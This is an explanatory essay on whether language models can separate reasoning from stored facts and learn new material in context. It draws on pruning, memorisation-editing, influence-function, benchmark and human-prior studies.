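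### A language model that has never read anything

In all these experiments, the network eventually trains on text, which makes it hard to tell what came from the synthetic data. Researchers can reduce this problem by specifying exactly what the network should inherit. McCoy and Griffiths (2025) used meta-learning to distil a prior over formal languages into a network, then trained the network on English. They knew which expectations they were trying to pass on, whereas nobody knows exactly what a network learns from coloured grids. But training on English still changes the weights, so the final network combines the prior with what it has learned since.

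In *Learning to Learn a Language*, Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026) left out training on English altogether. Like Patel, they start from the view that evolution gives a child the ability to acquire a language, not the language itself. Their Prior-Fitted Language Model has 300 million weights and was never trained on natural text. It reads real text only in its context, with its weights frozen. By the definitions used here, it has no knowledge of English, so any better-than-chance predictions it makes about English must come from its learning algorithm and the text it has just read.

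Each of its training sequences comes from a randomly built machine with between 8 and 32 nodes. Every node holds a number between −1 and 1. At each step, the nodes update their numbers from those of a few others, using randomly chosen formulas and a little noise. The machine then reads eight of its nodes as either 0 or 1 and outputs the result as one byte. Any other nodes stay hidden and act as memory. Some nodes change only every second step, every fourth, and so on up to every sixty-fourth, which creates longer-range patterns.

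The model trained on 150 billion bytes of this output, and each sequence came from a different machine. Computers also store text as bytes, so the researchers could then give the model Wikipedia articles in English, Chinese, Hindi, Arabic, Japanese and Korean. A byte has 256 possible values, so a model that guesses blindly needs eight bits to predict each one. The model started at eight bits per byte in every language, and after a million bytes of context it needed between 0.9 and 2.4.

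This is the clearest evidence that pre-training on data without facts can produce a learner that works on language. It doesn't show that the learner understands language, since a model can greatly reduce the number of bits it needs per byte by picking up spelling, common words and stock phrases. Conventional compression programs also start with no information about a file and improve as they read it. On computer code, the model needed 1.54 bits per byte, compared with 1.82 for PPMd, a strong program of this kind.

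The number tests are also less impressive than they look. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich gave the model a long series of zeros and ones marking which whole numbers are prime. After a million digits, it needed 0.28 bits to encode each new one. A predictor based only on how common primes are at that size would need 0.37. Ruling out even numbers above 2 would reduce this to about 0.30, and ruling out multiples of 3 as well would reduce it to about 0.25. So the model had found a useful regularity but had not come close to a general test for primes.

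The model's prior also contains a little information about real languages, because the researchers chose the settings of their random machines by how well the resulting models did on natural text. A handful of settings can't contain English vocabulary, but they can favour machines whose output statistically resembles language. This is rather like evolution working through a small genome, since success on the real task selects the prior but passes on almost none of the task's detail.

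A comparison with an ordinary language model shows roughly what knowledge adds. Stern and colleagues report 0.978 bits per byte on English web pages for a small model that spent 1% of its training on the automaton and the rest on text. The comparison is rough because the range from 0.9 to 2.4 comes from Wikipedia articles in six languages. English is probably near the top of that range, because each of its letters takes one byte. Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Hindi characters take about three, so 0.9 bits per byte in one of those scripts would mean about 2.7 bits per character.

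A model typically gives the correct next byte a probability of about one half at 0.978 bits per byte and about one fifth at 2.4. Knowledge of English could therefore save up to 1.4 bits per byte even after the other model has read a million bytes, or about 200,000 words, which is far longer than most prompts. It saves far more at the start of a document, where a model that knows no English gives the correct byte a probability of 1 in 256.

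## Can the facts be removed and the learner kept?

Training on data without facts can give a network some ability to learn, but Karpathy's cognitive core would have to be a capable model that has lost most of its facts or never stored them. Whether facts can be removed from an existing model depends on how it stores them. If facts and skills use separate weights, a developer could delete a fact, such as the capital of Mongolia, without harming the model's reasoning, but if they share weights, removing one will damage the other.

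### What fails first

One way to find out is to remove more and more of a model's weights and see which abilities fail first. Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, did this by pruning, which sets a share of the weights to zero. Their main method works layer by layer, adjusting the remaining weights to keep each layer's output as close as possible to the original. It involves no retraining and doesn't target facts in particular.

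They asked the pruned models questions with no supporting text, with a passage that contained the answer, and with a passage that contradicted the real answer. In the last case, a model could succeed only by giving the passage's answer. To test learning from examples, they gave the model a prompt with 32 sets of four whole numbers, each labeled according to the same newly generated rule, and asked it to label a new set.

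The table shows the share of weights that could be removed before accuracy fell by 5% of its original value (from 60% to 57%, for example). Accuracy is averaged over four models with 13 to 33 billion weights.

| Task | Weights removed |
| --- | --- |
| Questions without a passage | 30–40% |
| Questions with a helpful passage | 50–60% |
| Questions with a contradicting passage | 70% |
| Learning a linear rule from examples | 60% |
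| Learning a decision tree from examples | 70% |

Small models trained from scratch showed the same pattern, so it isn't just a side effect of pruning. In the OPT family, the model with 13 billion weights scored more than 5% lower than the one with 30 billion on questions without a passage. With a helpful passage, a model with 6.7 billion weights stayed within 5% of the largest one. Jin and colleagues suggest that a model needs more weights for every fact it stores, but could use one fairly small set of weights to run the same learning procedure on any task.

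The gap was narrower with a pruning method that needs less computation. It could remove 30% of the weights before recall suffered and 50% before learning a linear rule did. The surviving abilities are also only part of what a language model can do. Removing 60% of the weights from one 13-billion-weight model raised its perplexity on ordinary text from 6.6 to 10.0, and removing 70% raised it to 20.0. This means the model became much worse at predicting text, even if it could still find an answer in a passage.

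Pruning also falls far short of the 99.9% cut that Karpathy has in mind. With 90% of their weights removed, all four models had practically stopped working, with perplexities between 356 and 40,362. This doesn't rule out a small core, because a model trained to be small can be organised differently from a large one with most of its weights missing.

Jin and colleagues pruned either the attention layers of one model or its feed-forward layers, which process attention's output. Removing 60% of the feed-forward weights lowered trivia accuracy by 14% more than removing 60% of the attention weights. For learning a linear rule, the two kinds of layer mattered about equally. The facts seem to be concentrated in the feed-forward layers, but part of the learner is there too, so a developer can't shrink those layers to remove facts without risking some of the model's ability to learn.

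### Editing out memorised text

Pruning is a crude way to remove facts. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried to remove memorised text directly. They used OLMo-2, a model with 7 billion weights. Its pre-training text is public, so they could find passages that the model could recite word for word.

Their method relies on curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction (some particular combination of increases and decreases). Near the end of training, the rise is roughly

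½ × curvature × (size of the change)²

A change of 0.1 therefore adds 0.5 to the loss if the curvature is 100, and 0.005 if it is 1. Earlier research had found high curvature around memorised examples, because a small change to the weights is enough to spoil an exact recitation.

Averaging over many passages reverses this. Suppose a direction has a curvature of 100 for one memorised passage in 100,000 and zero for the others. Its average curvature is 0.001, while a direction with a curvature of only 1 for every passage has an average of 1. So over a large sample of text, the directions used to recite single passages look almost flat compared with those that many passages share.

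To find the flat directions, Merullo and colleagues ran about 20 million tokens through the model. For a matrix of weights W, they worked out the main patterns vⱼ in its inputs and the main patterns uᵢ in the gradients at its outputs. They then rewrote the matrix as a sum of components, one for each pair of patterns:

W = Σᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ

The curvature of each component is approximately λᵢμⱼ, where λᵢ and μⱼ are the strengths of the two patterns. The researchers kept the components with the highest curvature until these made up 60% of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero. They edited only two matrices in each of three late layers.

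Before the edit, the model could continue the memorised passages exactly for 48 tokens 99.9% of the time. Afterwards it did so 3.4% of the time. For historical quotations, which the researchers hadn't used in designing the edit, the figure fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. There was some general damage, since perplexity on other text rose from 19.0 to 22.8, but it was very uneven:

| Test | Before the edit | After the edit |
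| --- | --- | --- |
| Trivia questions without a passage | 78.0% | 64.8% |
| The same kind of questions with a passage | 76.0% | 72.0% |
| Common-sense questions | 75.1% | 73.1% |
| Evaluating true-or-false expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% |
| School maths problems | 67.5% | 44.7% |
| Counting objects in a list | 62.4% | 39.6% |

Across the main tests, the model kept 95–106% of its original score on logical reasoning and 93–99% on questions with a source in the context. It kept 74–86% on questions it had to answer from memory and 66–74% on maths.

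The loss in maths is awkward for Karpathy, who counts multiplication tables among the algorithmic patterns he would like to keep. In one problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model produced the same working as the original up to the final sum, 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260.

Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised its sums, or that exact calculation may depend on directions that few other tasks use. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Under either one, an edit that removes recitation also removes arithmetic. This may not matter much in practice, because a model can use a calculator for sums just as it can use a database for facts.

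The edit also cut accuracy on the rarest kind of fact the researchers tested, the names of companies' chief executives, by 78%, but hardly changed accuracy on countries' largest cities. The effect seems to depend on how widely the model uses a direction, whether for a fact or a skill. Sorting directions this way could suit Karpathy's purposes quite well, since he wants the core to keep some basic knowledge. But the researchers don't claim to have erased anything permanently, and they warn that memorised text may resurface after further training.

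### Facts and procedures in the training text

Karpathy would rather filter the training text than edit a finished model. That requires facts and skills to come from different documents, at least to some extent. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, traced answers back to the documents that had made them more likely. Retraining a model without each document in turn would be impossibly expensive, so they used influence functions, which estimate the effect:

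influence of document x = −∇f ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x)

Here f is the log-probability of the answer and L(x) is the loss on the document. H, the matrix of curvatures, accounts for how easily the weights move in each direction. The influence is large if learning from the document makes the answer much more probable.

"Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models" ranked 5 million documents by their influence on the answers of two models, with 7 and 35 billion weights. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 simple maths questions, such as finding the slope of a line through two points. For the smaller model, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the maths questions. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero.

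The documents that influenced the maths answers tended to show a method. For all 20 slope questions, the larger model's top 100 documents included a formula or code for calculating a slope. A document that helped with one slope question usually helped with others that had different numbers, whereas each factual question mostly depended on different documents.

The 5 million documents were only a small sample of the training text, so the worked answers might have been in documents that Ruis and colleagues didn't examine. They think this unlikely, partly because the sample did contain steps of the answers to 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, in documents that didn't rank near the top. But sums like 7 × 3 = 21 appear in so many places that a model could memorise them without any single document having much influence, and still produce these results. Like the sheep problem, the results suggest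 that the method is general, but they don't show how the model does the sums within it.

This favours Karpathy's plan to filter the text. A developer could probably drop many lists of chief executives and keep the worked solutions. But the model also learned the formula for a slope from documents, so the resulting core would contain a great deal of knowledge about how to do things.

Different kinds of knowledge also require different amounts of text. In *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?*, Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues (2020) compared RoBERTa models, which learn to fill in hidden words instead of predicting the next one, trained on between 1 million and about 30 billion words. A model trained on 100 million words came within 9 percentage points of human accuracy at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, and training on more text added only 6 points.

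Common sense required far more text. In one test, a model had to work out what a grammatically ambiguous pronoun referred to, such as "it" in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big". Scores rose clearly only between 1 billion and 30 billion words. Scores on most of the broader tests of language understanding also rose fastest beyond 1 billion words.

So a model can learn most of its grammar from a small library, but the billions of words after that teach it facts and also seem to teach it what is plausible, which it needs to understand a story or notice a bad argument. The pronoun test gave noisy results, though, and Zhang and colleagues mention other research in which training on about 500 million words, repeated many times, worked almost as well as training on 34 billion for similar tasks.

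### Keeping facts outside the weights

Several recent systems try to keep facts separate from the start. Zhao and colleagues introduced the limited memory language model, in which facts go into an external database during pre-training. An entry might link "Mongolia", "capital" and "Ulaanbaatar", and the model writes a query when it needs a fact. The model is less likely to memorise a looked-up word if training doesn't penalise it for failing to predict that word. Anyone can correct a fact by editing its entry.

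*Co-LMLM* (2026) identifies two weaknesses in this design. Facts have to fit the three-part format of subject, relation and object, which makes it hard to record, for example, why a peace treaty collapsed. A badly worded query may also find nothing. *Co-LMLM* instead stores free-form text and searches it with a list of numbers taken from the model's internal state. The store can then hold more kinds of knowledge, but the model must understand what it retrieves, so it needs more knowledge of its own than a model that copies a name from a table.

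*Mixture-of-Memories* (2026) leaves an existing language model unchanged and adds several memories to it. A router sets how much the system relies on the model and on two fixed memories. New facts go into a separate store and take effect without retraining. This store bypasses the router because it may be empty during training, in which case the router would learn to ignore it and keep doing so after it was filled. The system shows how to add facts outside the model's weights, but the old facts remain in the original model.

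Among these systems, the compact model described in *HRM-Text* (2026) comes closest to a cognitive core. It does well on the maths benchmarks GSM8K and MATH, and achieves what the paper calls "nontrivial" performance on MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects. The paper takes this as a sign that reasoning can develop without memorising facts on the usual scale, and proposes adding an external store, which the model doesn't yet have. Maths benchmarks are a favourable test for this idea because they require little knowledge of the world, so a model could do well on them and still be very bad at working out why a company failed.

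*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) uses the term "knowledge-reasoning entanglement" for the problem that a model learns facts and ways of using them at the same time from the same text. It proposes training a model on abstract procedures before ordinary text, which may give the model better procedures to start with. However, the model still learns facts from the ordinary text that follows.

### Knowing what to look up

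Mowshowitz objected to the cognitive core on the grounds that skilled thinking uses knowledge. A doctor who sees an unusual rash can look up any disease, but has to think of a disease first. That takes half-remembered cases, a sense of which symptoms go together, and some idea of what is common. A doctor without these would have to search the whole textbook for every patient.

The open-book tests don't address this objection, because the researchers put the right passage in the prompt. The tests show that a model can still use a passage after losing facts, but not that it could work out which passage to look for. A better test would give the edited model a large library and count how often it found the right passage.

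The objection gets more support from the fact that models acquire common sense late in training and learn procedures from documents. Common sense and procedures are both knowledge, and both are clearly part of thinking. But the edited model's common-sense score fell by only two points, so removing rarely used facts need not remove the knowledge that thinking relies on most. Mowshowitz is probably right that there is no clean line between knowing and thinking, but a developer may need only a rough line to decide which facts to remove.

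### Does forgetting make a model more adaptable?

Karpathy expects a model without most of its facts to do better in unfamiliar situations, because it can't rely on what it has memorized. The experiments offer only weak support for this.

The best evidence for his prediction comes from the questions with a contradicting passage, which test whether a model can answer from the passage instead of from memory. After pruning, one model with 30 billion weights was 9.7% more accurate on them, though that is not the average gain for the four models. Jin and colleagues describe such gains as small and surprising.

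The curvature edit also improved a few reasoning scores. The largest gain was on true-or-false expressions, where the score rose from 76.4% to 81.2%, or 12 more correct answers out of 250. But the average score across the full set of 27 tasks fell from 49.9% to 47.5%. With that many tasks, a few are likely to improve by chance.

Merullo and colleagues got a clearer improvement from an image classifier they had trained with random labels on 10% of its images. The edit removed most of the memorised labels and raised accuracy on new images from 67.0% to 71.7%. But most of those labels were wrong, so it isn't surprising that the classifier did better without them. Forgetting a true fact, such as that Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia, might not help with anything.

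There is also evidence against the prediction. In Wei and colleagues' 2023 experiments at Google, the largest models, which presumably knew the most, were the most likely to follow reversed labels. A model can therefore know a great deal and still follow labels in its context that contradict what it knows. The result doesn't show that knowledge helps a model adapt, because larger models have other advantages too.

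Karpathy's own anecdote suggests a more direct test. Researchers could remove a coding model's memory of PyTorch's standard component while leaving its other skills intact, then have the original and edited models each extend a program like nanochat that uses a custom routine instead. If he is right, the edited model should stop suggesting the standard component and also use the custom routine better than the original does.

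## Can deployed models learn what their training data did not contain?

People use language models on things that no pre-training text covered, such as a company's internal procedures or a product released last week. Sutton and Byrnes expect models to fail when the material is new enough. Testing this requires material that a model can't have seen, so researchers have invented some, altered real documents, and looked for subjects that almost nobody has written about.

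### Learning from a document

For *CL-bench*, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had experts write 500 documents and 1,899 tasks that depend on them. One document sets out the legal system of a fictional country, and the model has to decide cases under it. Others describe an invented programming language or a new product. Some contain experimental measurements from which the model has to work out a scientific law.

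The experts made up some of the material and altered some, such as a historical event or a mathematical definition. The rest came from specialist or very recent sources, which a model could conceivably have seen. As a check, Dou and colleagues withheld the documents from a model, and it solved fewer than 1% of the tasks.

Tasks have an average of 16.6 yes-or-no requirements, and GPT-5.1 judges whether an answer meets each one. A task counts as solved only if the answer meets all of them. GPT-5.1 also did best of the ten models tested, solving 23.7% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 21.1%, and the average was 17.2%. Two other models agreed with GPT-5.1's judgements more than 90% of the time, so it doesn't seem to have favoured its own answers.

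The all-or-nothing rule probably makes the models look worse at learning than they were. If a model met each requirement 92% of the time, independently of the others, it would solve only about a quarter of tasks with 16 or 17 requirements. Real requirements aren't independent, but a model could still learn most of a document and get a low score.

In one task, a user asks for an urgent drone delivery of hazardous goods and wants to skip the safety checks with a command that doesn't exist. Gemini 3 Pro had the drone system's manual in its context and correctly refused to use the command. It had learned something from the manual, but the alternative plan it wrote couldn't have been flown because it left out the mandatory airspace request, the drone's number and the destination.

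The models did best when they could look up and apply explicit provisions. Every model solved more than 29% of the tasks on legal and regulatory rules, but they solved only about 11% of the tasks that required discovering a law from data or reasoning inside a simulated environment. Most also scored below 15% on new mathematical formalisms, the tasks in the benchmark closest to Byrnes's test with the linear algebra textbooks. This mildly supports his prediction, but Dou and colleagues didn't test people, so we don't know how well a person would do with the same documents.

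The information was available to the models. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026), a later study of the same benchmark, examined about 17,500 specification items and traced 95.5% of them to the task or its context. It also tested twelve existing methods for helping models use a context, and they did little better than supplying the full document.

All ten original models are now old. On 1 December 2026, AnotherWrapper's *Cl Bench*, a list of published scores, included three newer models. The best score was 23.8%, for Hy3 from Tencent, which developed the benchmark with Fudan University. None of the three is among the leading models of late 2026, so the scores are a poor guide to what the best systems can now learn from a document.

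### When prior knowledge gets in the way

Dou and colleagues also sorted the failures by cause, and a single answer could have several. Depending on the model, 55–66% of failed answers ignored something in the document, 60–66% misapplied something in it, and 33–46% broke the formatting instructions. The stronger models tended to ignore the document less often but misapplied it about as often as the weaker ones.

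Gemini 3 Pro might have left out the airspace request because it lost track of a long manual, or because most programs in its training data contain no such request. Both would count as ignoring the context, so we can't use the 55–66% figure to work out how often models rely on what they learned in training instead.

The benchmark contains material for a better test of whether prior knowledge interferes with learning. A model has no prior knowledge of an invented country's laws, but an altered historical event conflicts with the version it remembers. If models did worse on altered material than on invented material of the same difficulty, prior knowledge would be the likely cause. The experiments with reversed labels and contradicting passages did isolate this interference, but in models from 2024 and earlier.

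A model shouldn't always believe its context. If a document gives the boiling point of water at sea level as 80 °C, the figure is most likely a misprint, unless there are signs that the document describes an imaginary world. So a good learner has to judge what kind of document it is reading as well as the claims in it.

### A language from a grammar book

In an earlier test with a real language, Tanzer and colleagues in 2023 gave models a linguist's grammar of Kalamang and asked them to translate sentences. Kalamang is a language of western New Guinea with very few speakers and almost no presence on the web. Later explanations in a grammar book rely on earlier ones, as in Byrnes's textbooks, so any success at translating would suggest that a model can learn a connected body of ideas from its context.

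Aycock and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, separated the translated example sentences in the Kalamang grammar book from the explanations around them. Adding the explanations did not significantly improve translation over the examples alone. On one sentence about coconut leaves, the model did worst with the whole book and came close to translating "coconut leaves" correctly only when given just the examples. On another, it wrote "He/She", as a grammar book does to show that a pronoun has no gender, so it had apparently picked up the book's translation conventions as well as some Kalamang.

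This seems to conflict with CL-bench, where models applied stated rules better than they inferred laws from data. But an example sentence contains words that a model can reuse directly in its next translation, so simple matching, of the kind induction heads do, can produce much of the translation. A table of measurements rarely contains the answer to a new question. The Kalamang results therefore suggest that models could learn a lot of vocabulary and phrasing from a book without learning much from its grammar explanations.

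### Games without instructions

A document at least specifies what there is to learn, whereas the games introduced in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) come with no instructions. A system sees a grid of coloured cells and has to act to find out what its controls do, how objects behave and what counts as winning. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, designed the games to require only very basic prior knowledge, and reports that people can solve all of them.

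The ARC-AGI-3 score depends on how far a system gets and how few actions it needs compared with people. Blind trial and error therefore scores poorly even if it eventually succeeds. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) puts the average human tester's score at about 48% on the public games.

Models improved remarkably quickly in 2026:

| Date | Model | Score |
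| --- | --- | --- |
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

The first figure was the best at launch, and an April revision of the paper reported 0.50% for Claude Opus 4.6. The Opus 5 score comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and the November scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

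Some models in the same list of results are good at fixed puzzles but do very badly at the games. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, the two earlier benchmarks in the series, but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Evidently, a model that can work out a rule from examples somebody else has chosen may still be unable to discover one by choosing its own experiments.

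ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compared Astra with about 500 members of the public. On its higher-scoring harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. While playing, it wrote notes in its own shorthand about where objects were, how mechanisms worked and which moves to make next. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after models could finish the games.

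It is harder to know how unfamiliar the games were. ARC Prize doesn't publish the games it uses for these scores, but anyone can play 25 demonstration games, and a developer could build thousands of similar ones for training. *ARC-AGI-3* warned that developers' training data had come to target the earlier, static benchmarks. A model trained on similar games would be like the any-coin model when it receives a new coin. It would still have to learn the rules of each game, but it would have practised on games of the same kind. ARC Prize also points out that the games have fixed mechanics and definite goals, unlike most of what people have to learn.

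### One model, two scores

A harness is the program that connects a model to a test. It shows the model each new state of the game, passes on the model's actions, and determines how much of the past the model can still read. ARC Prize ran Astra on two harnesses, and it scored 62.7% with one and 99.9% with the other because of what each preserved from earlier in the game.

With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the private reasoning the model wrote before its earlier actions. When the history grows too long, this harness replaces older material with a summary (compaction).

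In July, OpenAI complained about the official ARC-AGI-3 harness, which discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Without its earlier reasoning, the model had to interpret the game afresh every turn. Keeping the reasoning and compacting the history raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that official scores exclude provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. It now publishes scores with and without those settings.

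The Standard score is fairer for comparing companies, but the Provider Adapter score is more informative about whether a model can learn an unfamiliar game, since we wouldn't test a person's learning by making them forget their reasoning after every move. The November scores are so high that they may come from the Provider Adapter harness, in which case the right comparison is with Astra's 99.9%.

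Reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts, also affected scores much more on the Standard harness. Depending on the setting, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% on that harness, but between 96.7% and 99.9% on the other harness. Extra thinking apparently mattered most when the model had to reconstruct what it had already worked out.

Some of this ability may not come from pre-training. OpenAI says it trains its models to reason privately before they act and keeps that reasoning in the conversation. Reinforcement learning could plausibly have taught Astra when to experiment, what to write down and when to return to its notes, while pre-training supplied the ability to read and use them.

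Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none", but that doesn't show what pre-training contributed, because later training had also shaped its weights. A better experiment would test the version of Astra from the end of pre-training on the same games. If it could learn from a record of another player's moves but couldn't explore sensibly on its own, that would suggest that pre-training gave Astra the ability to learn and reinforcement learning taught it to gather its own evidence.

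### Keeping what was learned

Astra's weights were the same on both harnesses and didn't change during a game. What it learned about a game was only in its context, which is why discarding part of the context did so much damage. This is Sutton's complaint on a small scale. When the whole context is discarded, the model is back where it started, unless a record exists outside the weights.

Developers can give a model a longer context so that it loses less information, but models use long contexts less well than short ones. All the models tested in CL-bench solved fewer tasks as the input grew, and Claude Opus 4.5's success rate was over 20% lower on inputs above 120,000 tokens than on those under 15,000.

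A model's written notes can outlast any one context. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested this kind of memory with Earthborne Rangers, a little-known board game in which a player explores a wilderness and completes objectives. *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reports that models didn't improve when they played the same opening section up to 30 times, even though they could take notes and knew that only the last fifth of their games would count.

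The models missed some simple lessons. In this game, damage removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round to damage and a random player loses 3.5, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 2.1. The models also tried few of the possible decks, although they had plenty of practice games to experiment in.

The July models also had difficulty using knowledge about the game that somebody else had written down. When Epoch AI gave them an experienced player's advice, they completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives out of 21, which left them far below the expert's 20. A more detailed guide, with step-by-step instructions, later helped more.

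Newer models do learn from practice. Epoch AI measures this by comparing a model's best score in two games played after eight practice games with its best score in two games played without practice. In July, the difference was about zero or negative. By October, according to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, practice raised Claude Opus 5.5's score by five objectives in one setting, and other leading models' scores by two or three.

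Epoch AI's October 2026 *EBR-bench update* reports that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in over half of its attempts by exploiting one very powerful card. The best human player had used the same card. Epoch AI has since banned the card to measure how well a model learns the whole game rather than whether it can find one trick.

Practice stopped helping much fairly soon, though. Epoch AI settled on running 10 games rather than 18 because the extra games made little difference. This fits Byrnes's view that learning in context can replace only a limited amount of learning in the weights. But poor note-taking could also produce this plateau. An outside audit in July found that the models' notes contained unresolved contradictions and many irrelevant anecdotes.

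In the game, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher when it summarized its history at 250,000 tokens than when it waited until its context was nearly full, while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower with the earlier summary. A summary loses information, but for some models it seems easier to use than the full record.

More elaborate tools don't necessarily do better than plain text. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* has 301 tasks in six sequences, which reward a system for using what it learned earlier in a sequence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average reward, 0.196, when it only learned in context. With Claude Code, a coding tool that manages the model's work, it got 0.185 and cost more to run. However, these are older models, and Snorkel AI sells training data.

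Notes and summaries partly answer Sutton's objection, since a model can reread them in a later session. But they preserve only what the model can put into words and use each time it reads them. A person who has played a game for months can often recognise a bad position at once without being able to write down how. Updating the weights during use, as Sutton proposes, is meant to capture this kind of learning too.

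Dou and colleagues prefer learning from context because retraining is expensive and risks catastrophic forgetting. Models also still learn much more easily from context than from retraining. When Zhang, Choshen and Andreas tested a small model, it answered questions about a passage better with the passage in its prompt than after a training step on the passage, even when they had prepared its weights for that step.

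## Does evolution explain why people need less data?

In his June 2026 essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that a person has heard or read about 200 million words by adulthood. He assumes 2,000 words an hour, which comes to about 210 million over 18 years of 16-hour days. He puts the training data of leading models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens and calls the gap close to a million-fold, though it is that large only near the top of his range. Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, or 75,000 times the human figure. With either gap, people seem to have much better sample efficiency, meaning they need less data to reach a given level of skill.

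A common defense of the models is that evolution was our pre-training, so a fair count of the data people need would include what our ancestors went through. Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold anything like pre-trained weights. Patel also argues that evolution could account for only the first trillions of tokens. After that, a model should learn new skills from as little data as an educated person needs, but developers still need huge amounts of data for each skill they add.

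The first reply assumes that evolution could reduce the data we need only by passing on something like weights. But inheriting a few general expectations might also greatly reduce it, and these would take up very little of the genome.

### A game without the usual cues

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues measured how much people rely on such expectations. They built a game in which a character climbs ladders, avoids spikes and enemies, picks up a key and reaches a door. They told players to use the arrow keys and finish as quickly as possible, but didn't tell them the goal. The researchers then made versions that looked different but had the same layout and rules. In one, for example, every object was a plain coloured block. A different group of 120 people played each version.

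| What the game's appearance hid | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| What each object was | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Which surfaces could be walked on or climbed | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| The same, with no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| What each object was and where the objects were | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All of these | 20 | 40 |

In the last version, people explored almost at random. The researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25 because so many people gave up, and many players said they could finish only by memorising the game.

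The most general expectations mattered most. Players who couldn't tell ladders from background could still work out what one ladder looked like and then recognise the rest. When every ladder looked different, they couldn't do this and took much longer. "Things that look alike behave alike" and "investigate whatever stands out" are rules short enough to fit easily in a genome.

The experiment doesn't show where the players got these expectations, though. They were adults with years of experience with objects, and nobody is born knowing that keys open doors. The newly hatched chicks that could recognise their first object from new angles are better evidence that some general expectations are innate.

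Dubey and colleagues also compared people with a reinforcement learner on a smaller game. People needed about 3,000 actions to finish it, or 6,500 after the researchers disguised the objects. The learner, which started with no knowledge of the world and sought out novelty, needed about 4 million in both cases. Disguising the objects reduced the human advantage from about 1,300-fold to about 600-fold. But the players still had other useful expectations, such as that things fall and that the left arrow key moves the character left. We can't tell how much of the remaining advantage came from those expectations and how much from a better way of learning.

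### Practice in the imagination

Since then, better algorithms have closed much of the gap on some games. EfficientZero V2 (Wang et al., 2024) learns a model of a game and uses it to plan its moves. With about two hours of play per game, and without any preparation from evolution, it beat the human benchmark score in 15 of 26 Atari games. It did very badly at some games that require long exploration for rare rewards, such as Private Eye, where it scored 100 points compared with about 70,000 for a person. Human expectations presumably help most in games like these.

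Ordinary language-model training doesn't include planning of this kind, so some of the human advantage may come from a technique that developers haven't yet applied to language models. Byrnes agrees that brains plan with a model of the world, but he thinks the count of experience should include imagined practice. AlphaZero played about 40 million games against itself, and he considers that number important even if nearly all of those games could have happened "in its head". A person replaying a memory pays less attention to their surroundings, so the replay takes the place of new experience instead of adding to it.

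Byrnes and those who think the gap is mostly an illusion also disagree about driving. Patel says that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Even counting the teenager's 16 years of physical experience, he thinks this is at least a thousand times less data than Waymo and Tesla have needed. Byrnes accepts the objection that the teenager isn't starting from nothing, but he argues that no existing general-purpose algorithm could learn to drive in 30 hours, even after the equivalent of 18 years of watching videos, reading books and exploring virtual worlds. He says companies would have used such an algorithm if it existed, because that would have been far easier than what they did.

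That last step is the weakest. A network that learned this way might be much too large for the computer in a car, and companies that want a product have little reason to build it. Byrnes rejects this explanation. But nobody seems to have run the experiment at full size, so the absence of such a driver is only moderate evidence that an important algorithm is missing.

### Sight and sound

Words are only a small part of what a child takes in. Koch and colleagues estimated in 2006 that a human retina sends the brain roughly 10 million bits a second. By the age of 12, a child has been awake for around 200 million seconds and has received about 250 terabytes from one eye. Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens, at 17 bits each, come to about 32 terabytes, so by this measure the child has had more data than the model.

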